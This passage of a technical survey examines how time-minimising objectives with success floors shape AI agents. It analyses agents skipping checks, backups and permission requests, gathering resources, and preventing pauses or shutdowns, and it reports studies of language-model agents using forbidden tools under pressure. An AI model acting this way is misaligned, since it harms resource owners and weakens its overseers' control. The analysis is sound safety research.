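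Retesting works only if the designer doesn't keep trying new candidates until one passes. If the designer ran the 59-trial test on 100 controllers, each with a true success probability of 0.95, about five would pass. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the designer can divide that 5% among the candidates, which raises the requirement to 149 trials each, or 14,900 in total. Screening all 100 with 20 trials each and then running the 59-trial test only on the chosen one takes 2,059 trials.

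The designer can compare the candidates with each other without running extra trials. When controllers with a true success probability of 0.90 get 20 trials each, their measured success rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. If the observed rates vary no more than that, the best estimate for every controller is close to the group's average of 90%. The apparent winners are then probably no better than the rest, and the designer has to look for slower controllers or lower the required success probability.

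A designer who cannot run many trials can instead build a slower controller whose success rate is above the floor. The vehicle that had to cover 100 m and pass an obstacle with 1 m of clearance took 8.2 seconds with a 5% failure rate. At that rate it would almost always fail the 59-trial test. Slowing it down enough to cut the failure rate to 0.1% gives it a 94% chance of passing but lengthens the trip to 15.5 seconds. If the test instead has 124 trials and permits two failures, a version with a 1% failure rate passes 87% of the time and takes 11.6 seconds. The 65 extra trials therefore shorten every later trip by almost 4 seconds.

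## What counts as a step, and which precautions are dropped

In the Delft simulator each step lasts a hundredth of a second, so counting steps and timing the flight give the same ranking. The two can differ widely for an agent that works through software, because one action may take a millisecond or a whole night, and the agent may start several at once. A designer who wants the fastest acceptable plan must therefore choose whether to minimise *clock time*, the time until the run ends, or the *action count*, the number of actions the agent takes.

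### One task scored both ways

Suppose that an agent has to convert eight files to a new format and merge them into one. Converting a file takes a minute, and so does merging. The agent has five plans, all of which meet the success floor:

| Plan | Actions | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the files one at a time, then merge | 9 | 9 minutes |
| Start all eight conversions at once, then merge | 9 | 2 minutes |
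| Run one script that does everything in order | 1 | 9 minutes |
| Hand the job to another agent | 1 | 15 minutes |
| Leave the conversions to a nightly batch, then merge | 2 | 10 hours |

An agent that minimises clock time starts all eight conversions at once. One that minimises the number of actions runs the script or hands the job over, since either counts as a single action. By that measure, even the nightly batch is better than converting the files one at a time, because waiting doesn't count as an action.

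In both the parallel plan and the script, a faulty conversion may damage every file before the agent sees any result. An agent that converts the files one at a time can look at the first result before it touches the second file.

Minimising clock time also favours making several attempts at once. In the earlier case, the agent can make up to four independent three-step attempts, each with a 0.6 chance of success. If every step lasts a minute, making the attempts in turn and stopping at the first success takes about 4.9 minutes and 4.9 actions on average. Making all four at once takes only 3 minutes but 12 actions. An agent that books a restaurant table with four simultaneous attempts ends up with about 1.4 unwanted reservations on average.

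For language models the usual unit is the *tool call*, a request to an outside program such as a search engine. Some calls cost the operator more than others. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that the result of a call stays in the text the model is working from, so the model processes it again on every later turn. If all results are equally long, the model processes a result 55 times in a run with ten calls, but only 15 times in a run with five. Halving the number of calls therefore cuts this processing by nearly three quarters.

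Clock time is the better measure when conditions keep changing while the agent works. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gives the example of laboratory work, where a late answer can ruin a reaction or a cell culture. It also mentions a controller by Öztürk and Artuner that gives an agent many tools or few, depending on whether it predicts that the agent can meet its deadline. If the withheld tools include the ones for checking results, the agent loses those checks when its deadline is tight.

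### The omitted check

Suppose a plan of six steps succeeds with probability 0.96, and a seventh step, which checks the work and corrects any error, raises this to 0.999. The check cuts the number of failures in 1,000 runs from 40 to 1, and most people would include it. But if the required probability is 0.95, the six-step plan is already acceptable, so an agent that minimises steps leaves the check out. The six-step plan exceeds the requirement by one percentage point, so the agent will also drop any other step that adds less than that to the probability of success.

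Raising the floor slightly restores the check in only some runs. If the agent may choose at random whether to check, it does so in about 26% of runs with a floor of 0.97 and about 77% with a floor of 0.99. It checks in every run only when the floor is 0.999. With a failure penalty instead of a floor, the agent always checks once the penalty exceeds about 26 steps, because the check prevents 39 failures in 1,000 runs.

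Some checks save time, so the agent keeps them whatever probability of success is required. For example, if one run in ten contains an error that would later take 15 steps to repair, a one-step check that catches it saves half a step on average.

The measure of time also affects which checks the agent drops. A test that runs overnight takes one action but many hours, so an agent that minimises clock time has more reason to skip it. Inspecting eight files at once takes eight actions but perhaps a minute, so an agent that minimises the number of actions has more reason to skip that. A check that can run while the agent does other work adds nothing to the clock time.

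It is hard to tell from a finished run whether a check was worthwhile. Ye and colleagues labelled the tool calls in 221 runs by two language models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools. They judged that removing 68% of the calls would not break the chain of evidence for the answer. They counted calls that verify a confirmed result again as removable. Many of the removable calls probably were a waste. But the seventh step in the example changes the outcome in only 39 of 1,000 runs. It would look removable in the other 961, and an agent that learned to drop it would fail 40 times as often.

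### Precautions that a higher floor does not restore

The check raises the probability of success, so an agent with a high enough floor will still run it. Asking permission can lower that probability. Suppose the eight files belong to someone who would refuse the conversion one time in ten. If a refusal counts as a failure, an agent that always asks succeeds with probability 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is below the floor of 0.95. Always asking is then unacceptable however little time it takes, and raising the floor increases the shortfall. If the owner would always agree, asking doesn't affect the outcome, and the agent skips it to avoid an extra action or a wait.

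A backup copy of the original files has a similar problem. It helps the agent if a conversion fails and it needs the originals to try again. If the agent can reach the required probability of success without a backup, it saves time by skipping the backup and overwriting the files. The owner may discover a week later that the new format has lost some data, but by then the run has ended and counts as a success.

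The agent's calculation may leave out other harms. Suppose another program still reads the old files and stops working once they are converted. If the designer has defined success as the existence of a correct merged file, this damage has no effect on whether the agent succeeds. Even a required success probability of 1 gives the agent no reason to check whether anything else uses the files. The agent will keep a step that protects something outside the definition of success only if that step also makes the task faster or more likely to succeed.

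### Does a time objective keep an agent modest?

A designer may want an AI agent that does a limited job and then stops. Arbital's example of an AI that must paint one car pink shows why requiring a minimum probability of success does not ensure this, since an enormous effort also meets the requirement. Minimising time as well has some clear advantages.

Aiming to finish as fast as possible with a required probability of success gives the agent a reason to stop checking. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the car is pink, and each further inspection halves the remaining doubt. If the required probability is 0.95, it needs one inspection. An agent that maximised the probability of success would never finish, because every inspection removes a little more doubt. Once the run has ended in success, further activity can't improve the score.

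The objective also limits the average length of the agent's activity. If an ordinary plan takes 20 steps and meets the floor, the fastest acceptable policy averages at most 20 steps, because the agent could use the ordinary plan instead. At most 2% of its runs can then last 1,000 steps or more, since 2% of runs at 1,000 steps each already add 20 steps to the average. This follows from the definition of all-runs time, whatever the agent's motives.

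But few steps or a short run need not mean a small effect on the world. An agent that minimises clock time may gather resources in order to finish sooner. Suppose that a job takes 1,000 minutes on one machine, that the agent can divide it equally among several, and that each extra machine takes a minute to obtain. With m extra machines the total time in minutes is

$$
m + \frac{1000}{m+1} ,
$$

which is lowest when the agent obtains 31 extra machines and finishes in about 62 minutes. Even for a 20-minute job it would obtain three and finish in 8 minutes. The time needed to obtain machines sets a limit, but the limit rises with the size of the job. The agent also has no reason to return the machines afterwards, because the clock has stopped.

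An agent that minimises the action count has more reason to delegate, because handing the 1,000-minute job to another agent counts as one action, whatever the other agent then does. Training already produces models that delegate. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that coordinates other models and tools while balancing correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences. That work shows why a designer has to decide whose actions count, though it is not evidence of harmful delegation.

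Interruptions can also add time, although a pause and a shutdown have different effects. If operators pause 5% of runs for an hour, the average clock time rises by 3 minutes. An agent that could prevent all pauses by spending one minute at the start of each run would therefore save 2 minutes on average. Under the action count, pauses add nothing and preventing them adds an action, so the agent would not prevent them.

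Under all-runs time without a failure penalty, a shutdown lowers the average time because it ends the run early, as any early failure does. The incentive to avoid shutdown therefore comes from the floor on the probability of success. Suppose operators shut down 10% of runs, shutdowns count as failures, and the agent would otherwise always succeed. It then succeeds in 90% of runs, and to meet a floor of 0.95 it would have to prevent at least half of the shutdowns.

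These objections describe what an exact optimiser would do if it had such options, but they do not show that trained agents behave this way. The case for limited ambition also rests partly on argument. Dima and colleagues, including Jobst Heitzig, give their agent a range of acceptable expected results, called an *aspiration*, and nothing to maximise. At each decision, the agent shifts the range, and narrows it if necessary, so that the range is still achievable after the chosen action. Their algorithm guarantees that the expected result falls within the range. A modified version of the single-criterion algorithm behaves like a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of always taking the best.

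Dima and colleagues have shown that an agent can meet a target without minimising time or anything else. Whether such an agent would be safer in practice depends on the criteria the designer adds.

### Language models under time pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure leads language-model agents to break safety rules. It gave twelve models simulated jobs in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, each with a safe tool and a forbidden one. The agents were told that both tools would complete the job and what harm the forbidden one would do. They then received up to twelve increasingly forceful messages, all using one of six kinds of pressure. One was time pressure, with deadlines that shrank from more than six months to less than an hour.

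On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% with it. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates under pressure combine six kinds of pressure, including time pressure, financial loss and threats to replace the agent. Sehwag and colleagues report that every kind raised the rate. But besides changing the deadline, the time-pressure messages stressed the consequences of delay, called for urgency and announced more frequent monitoring, and the later ones came from more senior people.

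The test also didn't offer a choice between a slow, safe method and a fast, risky one, because the safe tool always returned an error and an agent could finish the job only by using the forbidden tool. Agents under pressure also had more chances to use the forbidden tool, with up to 156 turns in the full test compared with up to 12 without pressure. A single use was enough to count, so part of the increase may come from the extra turns. The pressure messages probably mattered too, because for some models more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after one. A test of haste would need a safe tool that works but takes longer, and would vary only the deadline.

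In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) argue that a tight limit on time or steps can force an agent to choose between failing and skipping safety checks. They tested agents on travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario, under low and high pressure. The first pair of columns gives the share of safety rules the agents followed. The second gives the share of tasks in which they succeeded, whether or not they broke a rule. A justified refusal counted as a success if the task was impossible within the rules.

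| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, and Llama's fit it slightly. The other three models followed fewer rules and also succeeded less often, which looks more like a general decline in performance.

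Haste is again only part of the pressure. In one scenario, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using air travel, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. No plan could have satisfied both the rule and the deadline. The agent tried the trains and then booked a flight "as an exception". Jiang and Tang report that an agent in the same situation refused when the urgent wording was removed. This suggests that urgency played a part, but it is a single illustrative case.

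In a preliminary study, Jiang and Tang extended travel-planning tasks beyond fifty steps without adding a deadline, and the agents broke more of the constraints. This suggests that giving an agent a longer task does not by itself make it more careful.

### Training agents to make fewer tool calls

Training research more directly tests the effect of pressure to take fewer actions, because the reward depends on the number of calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the main way to teach models to balance success against resource use. It adds that efficient tool use also requires controlling when to stop and when to verify.

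In *OTC*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to minimise the number of tool calls while still getting a correct answer. They first added a reward for making few calls to the reward for correctness. The model learned to score higher by making fewer calls without answering correctly, which resembles the early failures that all-runs time encourages. Their final method multiplies the two rewards, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model made.

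Multiplying ensures that a correct run scores above a wrong one, but it doesn't set a floor on how often the agent is correct. One version of the method looks for the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer to each question. If that number is zero and the limit is four calls, a correct answer after m calls earns

$$
\cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+4}\right) .
$$

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if the model makes no calls and about 0.87 if it makes one. Suppose the model answers a certain type of question correctly 85% of the time from memory and 95% after one search call. Its average reward is 0.85 without the search and 0.82 with it. Skipping the search therefore earns more reward, even though it triples the number of wrong answers.

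In practice the loss was often small. Wang and colleagues compared their method with models that had learned from correctness alone, using two training algorithms called PPO and GRPO. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B):

| Questions, model size and algorithm | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 7B, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
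| TriviaQA, 7B, GRPO | 59.6% | 59.7% | 3.35 | 0.43 |
| Bamboogle, 7B, GRPO | 37.5% | 25.0% | 3.64 | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions, 3B, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| Natural Questions, 3B, GRPO | 40.3% | 44.4% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, 1.5B, GRPO | 26.7% | 20.0% | 2.0 | 0.6 |

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7B model trained with PPO made 68% fewer searches and was almost as accurate, so most of its earlier searches had evidently added nothing. On Bamboogle, whose questions require several facts, the average number of searches dropped below one and accuracy fell by a third. The two smaller models also lost accuracy in some tests, although Wang and colleagues call the mathematics results preliminary.

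Besides changing the reward, Wang and colleagues told the search models to call tools only when necessary. In the search tests, the comparison models had all learned with PPO, so the GRPO results reflect a different algorithm as well as the new reward. This may explain why the 3B model's accuracy rose with GRPO but fell with PPO.

In one of their examples, a check disappears after training. Asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas both composed operas, the original model searched for each man and then for the full question. The model trained with PPO searched once, and the one trained with GRPO answered from memory. All three answers were correct, but the one from memory gives the user no source to verify, and measuring only accuracy misses that loss.

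Later results are mixed. A revised version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, lowers the largest reported reduction in calls from 73.1% to 68.3% and still reports comparable accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy, including a 14.2% drop in exact matches, in a comparison that used a 1.5B model and allowed only one call per question.

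*ToolSciVer* (2026) used OTC's efficiency reward to train a model that verifies scientific claims with visual tools. Adding the reward cut the average number of tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 and raised accuracy by 4.24 and 5.14 percentage points on two benchmarks. Both versions of the model had instructions that encouraged tool use, so there may have been more unnecessary calls to remove than usual.

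Ye and colleagues describe how such training can go too far. OTC's reference for a question is the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far. One lucky guess can therefore set the reference to zero, and every later attempt that looks something up earns a smaller reward. In their tests, a 27B model trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making no calls.

Their method estimates how many calls each task needs before training and keeps that estimate fixed. It also adds a penalty to a run if the agent fails to gather the evidence the task requires, so skipping a necessary search no longer counts as efficient. They trained models of three sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting. On GAIA, five of the six combinations succeeded more often than the untrained model while making fewer calls. The sixth matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer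 calls.

On four other sets of questions, the 4B and 27B models succeeded at least as often with fewer calls, but the 9B model succeeded less often in both settings. A designer could not have predicted from size alone which models would lose accuracy.

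## Objectives that reduce the pressure to hurry

An agent leaves out checks and backups because its objective penalizes every extra step. A designer can weaken that pressure while still requiring success. Each way of doing so has its own drawback, and some let the agent waste a lot of time.

### Success first, then time

The strictest remedy forbids the agent to trade any success for speed. Under the *safest-and-shortest* criterion of Teichteil-Königsbuch, the agent considers only the policies with the highest achievable probability of success and picks the one with the lowest success-only time:

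$$
\min_{\pi}\ T_{\text{succ}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\pi}(s_0) = P^{*}(s_0) .
$$

At the fork, this agent takes the safe route in every run. It needs 20 steps instead of 16.25 and never fails. It also keeps any check that makes success more likely, such as the seventh step that raised the probability from 0.96 to 0.999. But it still skips a backup or a request for permission that adds nothing to the probability of success.

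Trevizan and colleagues also put the probability of success first, but they break ties by average time over all runs, including failures. Suppose two routes both succeed with probability 0.96, the highest achievable. The first takes 20 steps when it succeeds and 2 when it fails. The second takes 19 steps when it succeeds and 100 when it fails. Teichteil-Königsbuch's agent takes the second route because it counts only the steps in successful runs. Trevizan and colleagues' agent takes the first, which averages 19.28 steps over all runs, compared with 22.24 for the second.

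Ranking success first can also produce an agent that never reaches the goal. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, the best achievable probability of success is 0.95, and waiting a step at the start doesn't change it. Waiting therefore looks as good as setting out, so the agent may wait forever. His equations avoid this problem if every action has a positive cost, as it does when each step takes time, because waiting forever then costs more than any policy that reaches the goal.

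A similar trap appears in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025). In *lexicographic* planning, a lower-ranked objective only breaks ties in those above it. Their planner can rank the worst single hazard of a run above its total time. A robot that has to pass a dangerous doorway can then keep its worst hazard low by pacing up and down a safe corridor forever. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps in a run. Their measure also doesn't count how many hazards the robot passes. If each doorway carries a 1% risk of a crash, passing ten counts as no worse than passing one, although the total risk is almost 10%.

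### The price of a negligible gain

Freire and Delgado (2017) object in *GUBS* that an agent that always puts success first will accept any delay for the smallest gain in reliability. Suppose one route takes 1,000 steps and always succeeds, while another takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9999. The agent chooses the first route. Over 10,000 runs, it takes 9.9 million extra steps, or about 115 days at one step per second, to prevent an average of one failure.

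Their example resembles the River benchmark, with a bridge 10,000 metres upstream. Each attempt to move across the water succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer one row towards the waterfall. If the swimmer started ten rows above the waterfall and needed four successful moves to reach the far bank, they would be swept over the waterfall about once in 62,000 crossings. An agent that puts success first would still walk to the bridge to avoid that risk.

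Whether this is unreasonable depends on how bad a failure would be. A climber might well spend 115 days to avoid a death, but few people would do so to avoid missing a concert. The criterion also relies on differences in probability that are too small to measure in practice. It takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a route succeeds with probability above 0.9999, so an error in the model could easily be larger than the gain for which the agent gives up 990 steps.

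One compromise is to let the agent fall slightly short of the highest achievable probability of success. At the fork, a tolerance of 0.05 is the same as a success floor of 0.95, so an agent that minimises all-runs time again takes the shortcut in a quarter of its runs.

### One utility for success and time

Freire and Delgado instead combine success and time in a single score. Under their GUBS criterion, which scores a run by the utility u(C) of its cost plus a bonus K for success, the agent maximises

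$$
\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\,u(C)\,] + K\,P^{\pi}(s_0) .
$$

The objective should rank any successful run above any failed one, and a lower-cost success above a higher-cost one. Both rules hold if $u$ always decreases and stays between $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$, and $K > U_{\max} - U_{\min}$.

These rules compare single runs, and an agent that follows them may still choose a policy that fails more often. Freire and Delgado prove a limit on how much more often. A policy that succeeds with probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

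$$
\frac{P'}{P} \;>\; \frac{K}{K + U_{\max} - U_{\min}} .
$$

If utilities range from 0 to 1, a bonus of 1 for reaching the goal guarantees at least half of the highest achievable probability of success, and a bonus of 19 guarantees at least 95% of it. With a bonus above 89, a policy that succeeds 89% of the time can't score higher than one that succeeds 90% of the time, even if the first takes 1 unit of time and the second takes 1,000. These guarantees hold for every task, but a fixed penalty for failure doesn't provide them on long tasks.

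The designer cannot tell from the limit how often the agent will succeed. At the fork, with a utility of $0.9^{C}$ and a bonus of 1.5, the safe route scores 0.12 + 1.5 = 1.62 and the shortcut scores 0.8 × (0.59 + 1.5) = 1.67, so the agent takes the shortcut and succeeds in 80% of runs. If the agent first has to walk 20 steps to reach the fork, the shortcut still saves 15 steps, but with the same two parameters the safe route scores 1.51 and the shortcut 1.26. The agent then takes the safe route and succeeds in 100% of runs.

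This happens because, under this utility function, each further step of delay matters less than the one before, while the bonus stays the same. A delay during the run has the same effect, so an agent that reaches the original fork two steps late already prefers the safe route. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, prove more generally that, for exponential utilities, once a run's accumulated cost is high enough, the agent prioritises success over cost for the rest of the run. An agent that minimises success-only time instead takes more risks when it is late.

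Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a grid version of the river, five columns wide and 100 rows long. Crossing by the bridge had a cost of 201 and always succeeded. In the water, the current carried the agent downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 at each move, depending on the version. With a bonus of 1, the agent succeeded more than 96% of the time in every version, far above the guaranteed 50%. In the strongest current, however, GUBS gave a lower probability of success for a given average cost than a failure penalty or discounting. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the shape of the utility function, and a flatter one gave better results.

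In the 2019 experiments, even walking along the bank carried a 1% risk of falling in at each step, so no policy was certain to succeed. Freire and colleagues compared GUBS with a criterion that puts success first and uses the same utility function to break ties:

| River length | Criterion | Probability of success | Success-only cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rows | success first | 0.921 | 47.8 |
| 50 rows | GUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
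| 100 rows | success first | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 rows | GUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

These results support the objection to strict priority. On the longer river, the agent took about a third fewer steps, and its probability of success fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The results also show that the parameters give little control over this trade-off. With the same utility and bonus, the agent saved about 23 steps for each percentage point of success it lost on the shorter river, and about 160 on the longer one.

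GUBS also requires more memory, because the best action depends on the cost so far. An exact policy may need a separate rule for every cost up to 44 on the shorter river and 123 on the longer one. Freire and colleagues found that policies that changed at only five well-chosen costs scored almost as well. *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm* (Crispino, 2023) reports that a heuristic search can outperform the exact method when the state space is very large or there is a good estimate of the remaining cost. In other cases the simpler exact method may do better.

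### A time allowance

A designer who knows how much time is available can limit the time and let the agent maximise success:

$$
\max_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_{\text{all}}(\pi) \le T_{\max} .
$$

At the fork, an agent that takes the shortcut in a share α of its runs averages 20 − 15α steps. With an allowance of 18 steps, α must be at least 2/15, so the agent succeeds with probability at most 1 − 0.2 × 2/15, or about 0.973.

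| Average steps allowed | Share of runs on the shortcut | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80%, quitting in the rest | 0.64 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.867 |
| 16.25 | 25% | 0.95 |
| 18 | 13% | 0.973 |
| 20 | 0% | 1 |
| 100 | 0% | 1 |

An allowance of 16.25 steps produces the same policy as a floor of 0.95. The two objectives differ when the designer has misjudged the task. If the task takes longer than expected, an agent with a floor takes more time, while one with an allowance fails more often. Suppose the safe route takes 30 steps. With a floor of 0.95, the agent still succeeds in 95% of runs, but its average time rises to 23.75 steps. With an allowance of 20 steps, it keeps its average to 20 by taking the shortcut in 40% of runs, and its probability of success falls to 0.92.

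An allowance that is too tight brings back the pressure to hurry. If it is below five steps, the agent can comply only by quitting some runs at the start. If the safe route is the only one, the same happens at higher allowances. With an allowance of 19 steps, for example, the agent quits 5% of its runs at the start.

With a generous step allowance, the agent restores the checks it had omitted. When allowed seven steps, it adds the check to the six-step plan in every run, but it still has no reason to ask the owner's permission.

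An allowance that is too loose causes different problems. If the agent may take 100 steps on average at the fork, walking straight along the safe route and wandering for 80 steps first are equally good. The designer can fix this by having the agent prefer the faster of two equally reliable policies, but that rule has no effect when more time always makes success slightly more likely. The agent that has painted a car pink will then keep inspecting it until the allowance runs out, or use the time to gather resources that might help.

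An allowance does not fully meet Freire and Delgado's objection either, because it limits the wasted steps but the agent still uses the whole allowance. With an average allowance of 100 steps, the agent choosing between a 1,000-step route that always succeeds and a 10-step route that succeeds with probability 0.9999 takes the long route in one run in eleven. This adds an average of 90 steps per run and prevents about nine failures per million runs.

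The designer also has to say whether the allowance applies to the average or to each run. Allowing an average of 18 steps gives a success probability of 0.973 at the fork. If every run must reach the goal within 18 steps, only the shortcut is fast enough, and the probability falls to 0.8. A limit on each run is a deadline, so it also gives an agent that is running late a reason to take risks.

### Limits on named harms

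A single floor treats all failures alike, although getting stuck and injuring someone are very different. The designer can keep the floor and add a separate chance constraint for each serious harm:

$$
\min_{\pi}\ T_{\text{all}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\pi}(s_0) \ge p, \quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{harm } i) \le \delta_i \ \text{ for each } i .
$$

Freire and Delgado cite an early method of this kind, by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), which keeps the probability of entering dangerous states below a limit set by the user.

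Suppose the shortcut fails in 20% of the runs that use it: the agent gets stuck in 16% and hits a pedestrian in 4%. If the only constraint is a success floor of 0.95, the agent takes the shortcut in a quarter of its runs and hits someone in 1% of all runs. If the designer also limits collisions with people to 0.2% of all runs, the agent can take the shortcut in only 5% of them. It then averages 19.25 steps and succeeds 99% of the time, so it uses only one of the five percentage points of failure that the floor permits.

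A separate limit also stops the agent from replacing one kind of failure with another, as Otsubo's robot did when a higher penalty for hitting the wall led to more collisions with obstacles. But the limit protects only what the designer has listed. For example, the fork could have a third route that takes 12 steps, always reaches the goal and never endangers anyone, but crosses freshly laid concrete, which no constraint covers. With the floor alone, the agent would cross the concrete in 75% of runs and take the shortcut in the rest. With the limit on collisions, it would cross the concrete in 95% of runs.

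Protecting pedestrians has therefore increased the damage to the concrete. The agent still aims to save time, so when the designer rules out one way to do that, the agent uses the fastest one left. Raising the floor to 1 would make the agent cross the concrete every time, because that route never fails. If the designer added the concrete to the list, the agent would take the next fastest route that causes only unlisted harm.

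### Several guarantees at once

The pressure to hurry weakens further if the agent has nothing to minimise. Randour and colleagues study *percentile queries*, which ask for a policy that meets several requirements, each with its own required probability. In their example, a commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes on at least 80% of days and spend at most 10 dollars on at least 50% of days. A taxi takes 10 minutes and gets there 99% of the time, but is too expensive. The bus is cheap but departs only 70% of the time.

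The commuter can meet both requirements by trying the bus once and taking a taxi if the bus doesn't leave. This strategy gets the commuter to work within 40 minutes with probability 0.997 and costs at most 10 dollars with probability 0.7. A second solution, which needs no memory, is to choose at random whenever the commuter is at home, trying the bus with probability 3/5 and taking a taxi with probability 2/5. The commuter then arrives in time with probability about 0.887 and spends at most 10 dollars with probability about 0.51, which is barely above the requirement.

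Both solutions satisfy the query equally well, although the first leaves far more room for error. A commuter who had to minimise average time would take the taxi as often as the spending limit allowed. Under this query, arriving after 30 minutes is as good as arriving after 10, so the designer is free to choose the policy with the larger margins.

Separate guarantees for two goals give only a weak guarantee of meeting both. Requirements of 80% and 50% ensure only that both goals are met on at least 30% of days. With the unfair coin, the commuter is both on time and within budget on 42% of days. If both goals must be met together, the designer has to state that as a separate requirement.

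A policy can also meet a guarantee that averages over conditions while always failing under a rare one. If trains are on strike one day in fifty, a policy that never works during a strike can still succeed on 95% of all days. Randour and colleagues therefore set a separate requirement for each set of conditions, as in their example with the strike and the blocked highway.

More requirements make planning harder. Randour and colleagues' general algorithm for percentile queries takes exponential time, and the policies may need both memory and random choices. The requirements may also be impossible to meet together. If the safe route at the fork takes 30 steps, no policy can succeed 95% of the time and also average at most 20 steps. Planning with both requirements reveals this conflict before the agent starts, while planning with only a floor or an allowance would have produced a policy without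 revealing it.

Another way to choose among acceptable policies is by how many disturbances they can withstand. A disturbance overrides the agent's action, as when wind pushes a drone sideways. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) define a policy's *breaking point* as the smallest number of disturbances that can push its probability of success below the required level, and they look for the acceptable policy with the highest breaking point. In their example, a drone that flies close to some trees may crash after one gust, so the most resilient policy keeps the drone further from them.

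The breaking point depends on whether one counts the maximum number of disturbances in any run or the average per run. In a small example with a required probability of 0.4, disturbing every run once does not break the policy, but also disturbing one run in ten a second time does. The worst-case breaking point is therefore 2, while the average breaking point is 1.1.

This objective discourages the agent from using up the permitted probability of failure. If a policy only just meets the required probability of success, almost any disturbance that makes failure more likely will push it below that requirement. But time doesn't affect the choice among acceptable policies, so the agent may take a very long detour to withstand one more gust. Grover and colleagues present this as a trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Their method also considers only the disturbances in the model, so it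 doesn't protect against any that the designer left out.

The following table applies these objectives to the original fork, where the safe route takes 20 steps and the shortcut takes 5. The row with a harm limit uses the earlier assumption that the shortcut injures someone in 4% of runs.

| Objective | What the designer sets | Result at the fork | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least all-runs time above a floor | floor of 0.95 | 95% success in 16.25 steps | uses up the permitted failure |
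| Success first, then time | nothing | 100% success in 20 steps | any delay is acceptable for the smallest gain |
| GUBS | utility $0.9^{C}$, bonus of 1.5 | 80% success in 5 steps | success rate changes from task to task |
| Time allowance | average of 18 steps | 97.3% success in 18 steps | a longer task than expected causes failures |
| Floor with a harm limit | floor of 0.95, injuries in at most 0.2% of runs | 99% success in 19.25 steps | unlisted harms have no protection |
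| Several guarantees | floor of 0.95, average of at most 20 steps | 95% to 100% success in 16.25 to 20 steps | may be impossible to meet, and leaves the final choice open |
| Highest breaking point | floor of 0.95, list of disturbances | depends on the disturbances | ignores time and unlisted disturbances |
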